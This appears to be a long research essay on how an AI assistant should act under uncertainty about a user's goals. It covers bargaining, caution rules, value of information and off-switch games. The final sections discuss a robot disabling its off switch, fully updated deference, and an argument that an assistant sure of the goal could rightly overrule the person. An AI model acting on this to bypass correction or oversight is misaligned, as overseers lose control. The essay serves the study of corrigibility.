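For W the same sum is 43, which leaves 13 units to share out. The product is highest when each goal's part of the sum rises by its weight times 13, which is 4.7 for A, 2.4 for B and 5.9 for C. Dividing these increases by 4, 5 and 4 gives expected gains of 1.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The lottery with these gains selects Z with probability 72%, Y with 15% and X with 13%.

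This lottery has a higher expected score than W under every goal, but it has a 28% chance of ending in X or Y, each of which is worse than W under one goal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to this feature of bargaining. They imagine a donor who cannot decide between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and few of them would consider a coin toss for the whole sum equally good. But if the value of a donation is proportional to its size, Nash bargaining rates a suitably weighted coin toss as highly as the split it recommends. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant have since developed another account meant to support splitting donations in proportion to one's confidence in each theory.

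The result also depends on the disagreement point. In ethics, there is no fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several possibilities, including doing nothing, the random dictator, and the combination of each theory's worst available score. For Ruth's goals, the worst scores are 0, 0 and 4. If we use these as the disagreement point and allow lotteries, the assistant chooses X with probability 36% and Y with probability 64%, and never chooses Z.

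W is a more natural disagreement point for an assistant, because it is what would happen without the assistant's help. If Ruth's true goal is among the candidates, bargaining from W also guarantees her an expected score at least as high as she would get without that help.

But that guarantee lets even a candidate with very little weight block a change. In the example with four weekly choices, Ruth's own policy is already perfect under C, so an assistant that bargains from it can only copy her. Greaves points out a similar problem with a theory that values all outcomes equally. Every gain under that theory is zero, so every product is zero and the rule cannot choose between the options. The problem is worse under the PreDCA rule, because a utility function that gives everything the same score is about as simple as possible and so starts with a lot of support.

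The assistant could safely drop a goal of that kind, but opposite goals are harder to deal with. If the opposite of A took three bits to describe, it would have a sixth of A's weight. Anything that raises the expected score under A lowers it under the opposite goal, so a bargain that includes both can't change A's score. In a weighted sum, the opposite goal would cancel only a sixth of A's influence. Since the PreDCA rule never eliminates a goal, the assistant must draw up a shortlist before it can bargain.

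Another difficulty is that the result of bargaining can depend on how one groups decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally confident in two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. The donation matters much more under her utilitarian theory, while the choice about killing matters much more under common-sense morality.

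If Jenny considers both choices together, bargaining from the worst scores settles each choice by the theory under which it matters more. She lets the two die and donates the money to reduce extinction risk. Together these choices score 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories. If she considers the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. An assistant makes thousands of small decisions and cannot consider them all at once. The weighted sum avoids this problem as long as the scores for separate decisions add up.

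### Kosoy's two-stage specification

Kosoy's 2023 overview combines expected value with bargaining. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI identifies the user and infers one utility function for that user. It discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one. It then finds the policy with the highest expected utility, counting only the utility of the user in each hypothesis.

Kosoy thinks this simplest version is probably not the best way to combine preferences across hypotheses. She suggests a second stage in which all the possible users take part in Nash bargaining, each with their own beliefs and utility function. The policy from the first stage serves as the disagreement point.

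If we applied both stages directly to A, B and C, the second stage would change nothing, because the first selects X and no other option or lottery scores as highly under A. More generally, if every goal has positive weight and a policy has the highest weighted sum, no other policy can do better under one goal without doing worse under another.

Kosoy's version leaves room for a bargain because a possible user may care about worlds in which she is not the user. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. Mia is the user in one, Lena is the user in the other, and both women give each world a probability of one half. In each world, the AI can do either something worth 3 to the user there or something worth 5 to the other woman.

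The first stage counts only the user in each world, so the AI does the thing worth 3 to her, and each woman's expected utility is half of 3, or 1.5. If the AI in both worlds instead did the thing worth 5 to the other woman, each woman's expected utility would be 2.5. This would be acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other. Kosoy gives the lack of such trade as a reason to improve on the first stage.

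Neither stage deals with several candidate goals for one user. Suppose the assistant knew that Ruth was the user and that her policy was 1110. It would have only one hypothesis about the world, but goals A, B and C would all remain possible. If it inferred only the goal with the most weight, C, it would choose Y, whereas it would choose X if it used the weighted sum of the plain scores across all three goals.

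One could extend the specification by splitting each hypothesis into three, one for each of Ruth's possible goals. The first stage would then need a common scale for those goals. The second stage would include three possible Ruths, each with a different goal, though this need not mean that anything in Ruth's mind is bargaining. Because all three have the same beliefs and live in the same world, they could not make the kind of trade that Mia and Lena can.

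### Unlikely goals with enormous stakes

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if a tiny probability of an enormous value can dominate the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects cannot feel anything. But about 10^19 insects are alive at any time, more than a billion per person, so she spends nearly all her time and money trying to reduce their suffering.

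Suppose there is another candidate goal for Ruth, E, with a weight of one in a thousand. Under E, a fifth option, T, scores 10,000 and every other option scores 0. T scores 0 under A, B and C. Its weighted sum is 10, almost twice that of X, so the assistant would choose T and give up everything Ruth probably wants for a goal she almost certainly doesn't have.

My Favourite Theory and majority voting would ignore E. Bargaining from W, with lotteries allowed, would give T a probability of about 1 in 4,300. That probability would stay the same even if T scored ten billion under E.

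Fanaticism is a serious danger if the assistant uses the PreDCA weights with unscaled scores, because a short program can multiply a goal's scores by an enormous number. If multiplying them by 10^100 added 20 bits to the goal's description, its weight would fall by a factor of only about a million. Scaling every goal's scores to a range of 1 prevents this, while variance normalisation gives weaker protection.

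Bargaining can also favour an unlikely goal if the disagreement point is bad enough. Suppose Ruth is ill and the assistant has to choose between two treatments.

| Option | Likely goal (99%) | Unlikely goal (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 1 | 0 |
| Second treatment | 0 | 1 |
| No treatment | −1,000 | −0.1 |

If no treatment is the disagreement point, Nash bargaining selects the second treatment. Under the likely goal, the first treatment gains 1,001 over no treatment and the second gains 1,000, so the difference between them hardly affects the product. Under the unlikely goal, the gains are 0.1 and 1.1, and this elevenfold difference affects the product more, even when raised to the power of 0.01. The expected-value rule selects the first treatment, because its weighted advantage under the likely goal is 0.99, while the second's under the unlikely goal is 0.01. According to Greaves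 and Cotton-Barratt, results like this arise when the disagreement point is terrible under the likely theory and only slightly bad under the unlikely one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a good rule should avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) argues that the alternatives are worse. For example, anyone who rejects fanaticism has to turn down some attractive trade-offs and let their rankings depend on distant events that their choice cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. His argument concerns the moral value of uncertain outcomes, so it gives little reason to let E control Ruth's life if E's huge scores come only from an arbitrary choice of unit.

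In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the expected-value rule, and they name fanaticism as the most plausible reason to disagree. They leave the question open in the published version (2024). The case for bargaining is weaker for Ruth's assistant. The assistant can limit the influence of unlikely goals by giving every goal the same range, although that choice of scale needs its own defence. No scale can stop an unlikely goal from blocking a bargain, so the assistant would have to decide which goals to leave out. Leaving out a goal with a weight of one in a million could change its decision from W to Z.

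## Guarding against serving the wrong goal

The expected-value rule selects X on the plain scores. But if Ruth's goal turns out to be B, X is the worst of the four options, and she would have been better off with no help. Some decision rules accept a lower average score to limit how bad the outcome can be.

### Worst scores, regret and bad tails

Maximin selects the option with the highest worst score:

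maximise over o: min_i U_i(o)

Maximin selects Z, which never scores below 4. W never scores below 3, and X and Y each score 0 under one of the goals. The rule ignores the weights. It also compares scores under different goals, so it depends on each goal's zero point as well as its unit. Adding 10 to every score under B and C changes no preference under either goal, but it raises X's worst score to 10 and leaves Z's at 4, so maximin then selects X.

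Minimax regret finds each option's largest regret under any goal and selects the option for which this is smallest:

minimise over o: max_i [max_o′ U_i(o′) − U_i(o)]

The zero points cancel, because the rule only subtracts scores under the same goal. The units still matter, as the table shows.

| Option | Worst score | Largest regret | Largest regret with every range set to 1 | Average over the worst half |
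|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| W | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3.0 |

On the plain scores, minimax regret selects X, the same option as the expected-value rule. When the scores are rescaled to equal ranges, it selects Z. An assistant therefore still has to choose a common scale, even if it is cautious. The selection also depends on which other options are available. A fifth option that scored 12 under B and 0 under A and C would never be selected, but it would increase every other option's regret under B. On the plain scores, the rule would then switch from X to Z.

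Conditional value at risk takes the weights into account. It is the average score over the worst part of the weight, called the tail. For X, the worst half consists of all of B's weight (2/11) and most of C's (3.5/11), so the average is (2 × 0 + 3.5 × 4) ÷ 5.5 = 2.5. For a tail that holds a share τ of the weight, the general formula is

max_c [c − (1/τ) Σ w_i max(0, c − U_i(o))]

where c is a cut-off score. For X, the best cut-off is 4, which again gives 2.5. If the tail includes all the weight, the rule is the expected-value rule, and as the tail shrinks towards nothing, it approaches maximin. With Ruth's weights it selects Z until the tail exceeds 80%, and X after that.

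### One absurd candidate

Suppose another candidate goal, F, has a weight of one in a million. Under F, any help from the assistant is a disaster, so X, Y and Z score −100 and W scores 0. Maximin now selects W, and so does minimax regret on the plain scores. With equal ranges, all four options tie under minimax regret because each has a largest regret of 1. F determines these results even though it almost certainly isn't Ruth's goal. Since the PreDCA rule never eliminates a candidate, the list will usually include something like F.

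One could drop the candidates with the lowest weights. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves that if the remaining candidates hold at least 95% of the probability, the option with the highest worst-case score among them will reach that score with a probability of at least 95%. Choosing which candidates to drop so that the guaranteed score is as high as possible gives the option with the best value at risk, which is the highest score an option reaches with the required probability.

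But value at risk is unaffected by how an action scores under the dropped goals. If the guarantee has to hold with a probability of only 80%, the assistant can drop B, which has 18% of the weight. X's guaranteed score is then 4, the same as Z's, and it would still be 4 if X scored minus a million under B. With the PreDCA weights, a 1% cut-off would remove the wiser notion of happiness if it took ten more bits to describe than the chemical one. Applying a cut-off to each candidate separately could also remove a well-supported goal if its weight were split among a hundred slightly different versions.

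Averaging over a tail keeps every candidate but limits the influence of unlikely ones. If a goal has weight w, changing an option's score under it by d points changes the tail average by at most d × w/τ. With a tail of one half, F lowers Z's average by only about 0.0002, so the assistant still selects Z. But this protection works only if scores are bounded. If F scored the assistant's help at minus a hundred million, it would dominate the tail average too.

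Another repair measures each option's gain over a safe baseline, W. The worst gain is −3 for X, −3 for Y and +1 for Z, so Z wins wherever each goal's zero point is set. This doesn't help with F, because W has a gain of 0 under every goal and every other option has a large loss under F, so W wins once F is included. Averaging each option's gains over the tail of its worst cases deals with both problems. Over the worst half, Z's average gain is 1.0, with or without F, while X and Y have average losses.

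### Planning for uncertain rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to planning when each reward is known only to lie between two bounds. If their method returns a policy with a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward within the bounds. They prefer regret to maximin because regret penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would do better under that reward. A candidate that scored every option at −100 would make all the options tie under maximin but add no regret to any of them.

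When a plan involves several choices, the worst goal should stay the same throughout, since the person's goal does. In the four-choice example, Ruth's own policy, 1110, has a worst total of 3 under A, B and C, and every other policy has a lower worst total. If we instead pick the worst goal afresh for each choice, every answer about the hike is wrong under some goal, and so is every answer about the walk. The best possible total is then 2, and four policies tie. Regan and Boutilier avoid this excessive pessimism by requiring one consistent reward, but this makes the computation much slower.

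They tested the method on 20 random problems with ten situations and five actions in each. After each step, the program could ask whether a particular reward was above some value. Minimax regret produced policies much closer to the true optimum than maximin did. When the program asked about the rewards that mattered most to its current plan, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, with about 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remaining. An assistant can therefore act well without knowing the goal exactly, provided it knows the parts that affect its decision. In these tests, however, the true reward always lay within the bounds and the answers were always correct.

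Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treated a reward that a designer writes down as evidence about what she wants. They assume she chose it with a particular environment in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Suppose she tests a robot on dirt and grass, and it later meets lava. Rewards that penalise lava, ignore it or favour it all explain her choice equally well, since the value placed on lava doesn't affect what the robot does on dirt and grass. The robot samples possible rewards and plans for the worst one.

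The researchers tested this on small maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or the target.

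The robot avoids lava because a single sampled reward can determine the worst case, which is also how F came to determine what Ruth's assistant did. On these maps, the rewards that penalise lava are as well supported as the others, so dropping unlikely candidates would do no harm. Under a rule that penalises long descriptions, they would be less likely because an exception for lava takes extra bits, and a cut-off might remove the one candidate that would have kept the robot away from lava.

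Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noticed that worst-case planning depends on the zero point of each reward. They compared three reference points: the robot's starting position, the average behaviour in training, and the whole range of possible routes. The average behaviour in training worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. Choosing the worst reward separately at each step also worked better than choosing one for the whole route, even though it is more pessimistic. They suspect this was because no single reward in their small sample gave a low value to every kind of terrain.

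### Trading the average against the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let the user choose how cautious the learner should be. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (average over the tail)

At λ = 1 this is the expected-value rule, and at λ = 0 only the tail counts. For Ruth's options and a tail of one half, BROIL would select X if λ is above 0.59 and Z if λ is below that.

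In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in an ageing machine. Doing nothing was cheap on average but carried a small risk of a very high cost, and that risk grew as the machine aged. The researchers sampled 2,000 possible rewards and used the worst 1% as the tail. The expected-value policy never replaced anything. The most cautious policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so earlier. Policies between these two gave up a little average performance for a large improvement in the tail.

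The other test used a grid of white and red squares and one demonstration that kept to the white ones. The expected-value policy took a shortcut through the red squares. When BROIL measured each policy's gain over the demonstrator and considered only the worst 5% of the weight, it avoided red entirely. When it measured total scores instead, it crossed one red square, because white squares also carried high penalties under some of the sampled rewards, which made a long detour risky too. The cautious choice therefore depends on whether the method compares policies with a baseline.

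Brown and colleagues scored these policies on the same sampled rewards they had used for planning, so the results show that BROIL makes the intended trade-off if the weights are right, but not what happens if they are wrong. A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), describes how the comparison with the demonstrator leads the learner to imitate her where the candidate rewards disagree and depart from her where they agree that something is good or bad. Ruth's assistant could use the same approach, which would leave the hike and the walk as they are.

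More recently, Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposed dividing the estimated value of each action by a term that grows with disagreement:

score = μ ÷ [1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)]

Here μ is the average estimate, σ_m measures disagreement among the program's estimates, and σ_h measures disagreement among human judges, whom Singha simulated. The numbers λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. If we use the disagreement among A, B and C as σ_m, leave out σ_h and set λ and α to 1, Z scores highest at 3.0, ahead of W at 2.3 and X at 1.2.

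This rule also depends on the zero point. If we subtract 10 from every score, all four averages become negative. Dividing a negative average by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so the rule now rewards disagreement and selects X. Singha's proofs that the penalty works as intended assume that the average isn't negative.

Singha tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that paid a reward but were not the goal. Over the last 100 attempts, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and the cautious learner 274 times. Another table gives 141 and 10 visits for a grid of the same size. The cautious learner's average reward was 1.23, compared with 166 for the standard learner. Singha describes the lower average as intended because the traps inflated the higher one. But reaching the real goal earned a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the cautious learner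 seldom reached it.

### Armstrong on pursuing one goal too hard

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what people want once someone optimises for it. Armstrong argues that we can often fix this by putting more of what we know into the goals, without changing the expected-value rule.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make that rule cautious. *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) considers a true utility function that equals a known measure plus an unknown error. If every possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel, and the agent pursues the measure as if it were perfect.

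Sometimes this single-mindedness is justified. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that earns a point for each turn it spends on the correct square. The robot thinks the left-hand square is correct with probability 50.1% and the right-hand square with probability 49.9%, and it can't learn more. Its best policy is to go to the left-hand square and stay there forever. Someone who cared only about the right-hand square would accept this policy in advance if she didn't yet know which square would turn out to be likelier, because moving back and forth wastes turns.

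The result changes if each further turn on a square is worth less than the one before. Armstrong shows that even a very slow decline makes the robot keep returning to both squares. He thinks human values are like this, since a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both.

Suppose Ruth's assistant has ten hours a week to divide between two goals with weights of 60% and 40%. If every hour is worth the same, it should spend all ten on the more likely goal. If the value of working on a goal is the square root of the hours spent on it, the best split is 6.9 hours and 3.1 hours. Spending all ten hours on the more likely goal would then lower the expected value from 2.28 to 1.90, and would achieve nothing if the other goal were the true one.

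This protection is weak for goals with little weight. When value grows with the square root of the time spent, the best division gives each goal time in proportion to the square of its weight, so a goal with a weight of one in a thousand gets 0.04 seconds a week. If value instead grew with the logarithm of the time, the same goal would get 36 seconds, which is still not much if it is what Ruth really wants.

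Armstrong concludes that we need not worry too much if four conditions hold. The agent must average over the candidate goals rather than pick the most likely one. The true goal must be among them, without an unfair penalty on its probability. The goals must be on a common scale, and any diminishing returns must be included. He expects the condition about the true goal to be the hardest to meet. The length penalty in the PreDCA rule could easily violate it.

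The argument also depends on how the goals interact. If the robot could stand on a square worth 0.7 under the more likely goal and 0.5 under the other, it would choose that compromise without any special caution. But if a square were worth 1.5 under the more likely goal and −0.1 under the other, it would go there and harm the second goal.

Armstrong's earlier *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) builds more caution into the utility function itself. In its model, an agent has a fixed budget to spend on 1,005 things. The agent knows that people care about five of them and 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. Some of the 1,000 are 40 times as expensive to improve. If value is the average level of the things people care about, the agent neglects the expensive ones. If value is the lowest level among those things, and at least 40 are expensive, people almost certainly care about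 at least one of the expensive ones, so the agent has to look after everything.

Taking the minimum here assumes that, for people, plenty of one thing can't make up for the lack of another. That would suit Ruth if she wanted money, health and company together, but doubt about which one she wanted wouldn't be enough to justify it. The model also assumes that someone has listed everything people might care about and knows that more of each is better. Armstrong acknowledges both limits, and a commenter doubted that any agent could do the calculation with as many variables as real life has.

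### Doing no worse than the person would have done

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle is that an AI should not leave the user worse off, by her own standards, than if she had acted for herself. An assistant can miss a large opportunity without breaking this rule, but it can't harm her.

With several candidate goals, the constraint can take different forms. Suppose W is what would happen if Ruth were left to herself. If her weighted average score must not fall below its level under W, then X, Y and Z are all acceptable, and the constraint adds nothing to the expected-value rule, which always satisfies it. If her score must not fall under any goal, only Z and W are acceptable. A compromise is to limit the total weight of the goals under which she is worse off. X makes her worse off under B, which has 18% of the weight, and Y does so under A, which has 36%. A limit of 20% therefore permits X, while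 one of 10% leaves Z as the best choice.

The strictest version has the same weakness as bargaining from W, because F would rule out any help. F doesn't affect the version with a limit on weight, but that version treats a loss of 3 points the same as a loss of 3,000, so it would also need a limit on the size of the loss.

It is often better to compare an option with what the person would have done than with inaction. A robot that compares everything with its starting position stays there when it is unsure, which is reasonable on a lawn but dangerous on a motorway. However, the person's own conduct can be a poor standard. If Ruth would have left an illness untreated, even a treatment that barely helps her counts as an improvement. For options she has never had, such as X, the assistant has to predict her life with the option and without its help, then compare them under goals that her past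 choices may not distinguish.

### The price of caution

If the weights and the scale are right, choosing Z instead of X gives Ruth one point less on average. For an assistant with many users whose goals vary independently, good and bad guesses would tend to balance out, and users would gain about one point each from the bolder choice, X. With Ruth alone they don't balance out, because her goal is the same every time. If it is B, the assistant repeats the same mistake in every decision.

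Caution may also not need to be a separate rule, because a utility function already reflects how the person feels about risk, as in the example where an even chance of 100 euros was worth less than a certain 45. If the goals are on the right scale and the weights are true probabilities, penalising uncertainty again counts her dislike of risk twice. The better argument for caution is that both conditions are likely to fail. The order of A and C changed with one extra bit of description, and the choice between X and Y depended on the scale. Z does reasonably well under all three goals, so it is less exposed to mistakes in the weights or the scale.

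Caution also makes systems miss good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never joins a busy road because it gives too much weight to unlikely disasters.

The problem is worst when candidates oppose each other. Suppose one goal is Ruth's health and another is the exact opposite, on the same scale. As with bargaining, an assistant that requires no loss under either goal can't change her health at all. Under minimax regret, it would aim for a point halfway between her best and worst possible health, even if the first goal had a thousand times the weight of the second. Averaging the gains over the worst half of the weight is much better, since the assistant would improve her health as long as the opposite goal had less than a quarter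 of the weight. Under the expected-value rule, it would improve her health as long as the opposite goal had less than half the weight.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley recommends that systems making important decisions sometimes treat options as impossible to rank. He says such a system could then do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better action, treat the options as equally good, or do research to settle the matter. He considers none of these ideal. For Ruth's assistant, doing nothing means choosing W, which scores two points less than X on average and is worse than Z under every goal except F.

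## Asking the person and waiting for more evidence

The rules so far take the assistant's evidence about Ruth as fixed, but the assistant can also ask her. On the plain scores, X has the highest weighted sum, at 5.45, while an assistant that knew her goal before choosing would score 8.45 on average. The difference of 3 units is the value of information, the most the assistant should give up for a perfect answer.

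In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected score of an agent that uses it well:

Σ P(E) × max_f EU(f | E) ≥ max_f EU(f)

Here E is a possible answer, f is an option, and EU(f | E) is the option's expected score after that answer. The inequality holds because the assistant can always ignore the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) lists some of the conditions for this result. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and learning must not change its options or the utility function.

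### How reliable the answer has to be

Suppose Ruth names her true goal with probability p, and otherwise names one of the other two goals at random. If p is above 48%, the assistant should choose X when she says A and Y when she says B or C. Its expected score is then (36.5 + 56.5p) ÷ 11.

| Chance that she names her true goal | Expected score after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.45 | 3.00 |
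| 80% | 7.43 | 1.97 |
| 60% | 6.40 | 0.95 |
| 39% | 5.45 | 0 |

At 39%, which is only slightly better than guessing, the assistant has no reason to abandon X whatever Ruth answers. If the question takes one unit of Ruth's time and trouble, asking is worthwhile only when p is above 61%. If it takes two units, p must be above 81%.

These figures assume that the assistant is allowed to disregard her answer. If it has to act on whatever goal she names, even a question that takes no time or effort can make things worse, and asking helps only when p is above 42%.

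The cautious rules an assistant might use when it can't ask can also weaken its reason to ask when it can. Neth notes that agents who give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid free information because it may mislead them. Suppose p is 60% and the assistant judges every choice by its average score over the worst half of the weight. It would choose X after hearing A, Z after hearing B and Y after hearing C. Before it asks, the same rule gives this plan a score of 3.3, because a wrong answer can lead to a score of 0. Choosing Z without asking scores 4.0, so the assistant would rather not ask, although asking would raise its overall average score from 4.5 to 6.3.

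### Which questions separate the goals

In the four-choice example, all three goals favour bringing lunch and working the shift, so asking her about those choices can't distinguish between the goals. The table compares four questions, assuming she answers each one correctly.

| Question | Goals that imply yes | Information (bits) | Value (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should you bring lunch? | A, B, C | 0 | 0 |
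| Should you go on the hike? | A, C | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Should you walk to work? | A | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| Is your usual week exactly right? | C | 0.99 | 2.27 |

The question about walking is worth the full 3 units even though it can't distinguish B from C. Y is a best option under both, so the assistant only needs to know whether the goal is A. The question about her usual week provides slightly more information but is worth less, because a "no" leaves both A and B possible, and they favour different options.

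The third column measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal:

information = H(answer) − average H(answer | goal)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A good question has an answer that the assistant can't predict but could predict if it knew the goal. In active reward learning, a program chooses its own questions, often using this formula. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply active reward learning to neural networks that learn a reward from comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so a program that chooses questions poorly may have to ask a person thousands of them.

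The formula requires many plausible versions of the reward network, and training each one separately is slow. Zhou and Biyik instead estimate uncertainty along a small number of directions in which the network's parameters can vary, and update this estimate after every answer. They tested the method on simulated control tasks against four other ways of estimating uncertainty. It ran much faster than the others and needed no more comparisons to reach the same accuracy, but policies trained on its rewards were only about as good as those trained on the others'.

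Well-chosen questions can also overcome the length penalty. If the wiser notion of happiness takes ten more bits to describe than the chemical one, it starts at odds of 1 to 1,024. Suppose the two notions imply different answers to questions about living in a vat, and a person answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. Each answer in favour of the wiser notion multiplies its odds by nine, so four such answers would put it ahead.

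This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the habit that makes Ruth take the bus also makes her say that she shouldn't walk, the assistant learns nothing new from her answer. Questions help most when her mistakes in answering differ from her mistakes in acting.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework, was an early version of assistance games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used it in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, which gives the person an unknown utility U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also propose the action and wait, then act if she approves or switch off if she refuses.

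A rational person approves exactly when U is at least 0. Let G be the robot's expected gain from the cases in which acting would help her, and L its expected loss from those in which acting would harm her. Acting at once is worth G − L, and waiting is worth G, because her refusal removes the losses. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, waiting therefore adds

Δ = min(G, L)

This is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm, however confident it is that the action would help. The robot never has a reason to disable the switch.

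Suppose Ruth's assistant proposes X and will do W if she refuses. X is 7 units better than W under A, 3 units worse under B and equal under C. With her weights, G is 28/11 and L is 6/11, so asking permission adds only 0.55 units. It can help the assistant avoid a harmful action but not find the best one. Offering her a choice between X and Y would add the full 3 units, because she would pick X only if her goal were A.

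### Deferring to someone who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs more often when little is at stake. She approves with probability π = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

The term π′ is how quickly her chance of approving rises with U, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The last product is what the robot would lose if corrections happened at random. Uncertainty about the goal therefore favours waiting, but errors that weaken the link between U and her decision make waiting less useful. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has a fairly clear goal and a passenger who would use an off switch badly, so it shouldn't give the toddler one.

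A simpler model shows how reliable she must be. Suppose she gives the wrong decision with probability ε whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth G(1 − ε) − Lε. If the robot would otherwise act, waiting pays only when

ε < L ÷ (G + L)

For Ruth and X, the limit is 6/34, or 18%. Neth gives an example with a much lower limit. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so he should book without asking if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading. If the range were −40 to 60, he would ask unless more than 31% were misleading.

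Multiplying every possible gain and loss by a million doesn't change this limit, because L ÷ (G + L) stays the same. Larger stakes make it easier to justify the trouble of asking, but they don't give a confident assistant more reason to trust an unreliable answer.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by asking her, yet he would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem therefore still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that he will obey her. Whether he does depends on his prior beliefs about her preferences, which a designer may find as hard to specify as the right reward.

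Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study assistants that learn a person's utilities from her comparisons before deciding whether to defer. They prove that when the person makes mistakes, an assistant certain of her utilities should never defer. In 1,000 simulations, they gave the assistant 30 noisy comparisons drawn from a random utility function. A version that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and their decisions were broadly similar.

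Neth doubted that real systems could update exactly by Bayes' rule, since the computation is intractable in general. Benavoli and colleagues take the simulations to show that a rough approximation is much better than ignoring uncertainty. They accept that how an AI should keep updating as the world and its model of the world change is still an open question.

Forcing a person to compare options can make her appear to make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues describe a rational person with two conflicting utility functions who has to choose between options she can't compare. If the importance she gives each function varies a little from one occasion to the next, her choices will sometimes reverse. An assistant that assumes she has one goal will treat these reversals as unreliability and may stop deferring to her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting her answer that neither option is better,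 which restores the result that deferring to a rational person is never worse.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Ruth can judge an option reliably only if she knows what it involves. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. The table gives the value of running the code in each of the four equally likely cases. Not running it is worth 0.

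| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. Even though she makes no mistakes, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run old code without asking and wait for her only when the code is new. This adds the 3 units she would have refused on the old system, where she can't tell good code from bad, and raises the average to 1.75.

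Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. If one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But if they can exchange only a limited amount of information, the assistant may defer less often than if they couldn't communicate at all. These results assume a single decision and no penalty for asking questions.

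### An assistant with nothing left to learn

Suppose the assistant has studied Ruth for so long that it can predict all her answers. When she refuses X, it learns nothing, so the reason for deferring disappears. *Human Control* (2023) cites an article on the website Arbital that calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The problem can arise even if the assistant is uncertain of her goal. If it expected the refusal, the weights stay at 4/11, 2/11 and 5/11, and X still has the highest weighted sum.

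The off-switch models support this objection, because the gain from waiting falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it observes everything relevant that the person observes.

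One could reply that such an assistant would be right to overrule her, because if it knows her goal and she is making a mistake, obeying her would leave her worse off by her own standards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that a robot that acts on an imperfect person's inferred preferences can serve that person better than one that follows orders.

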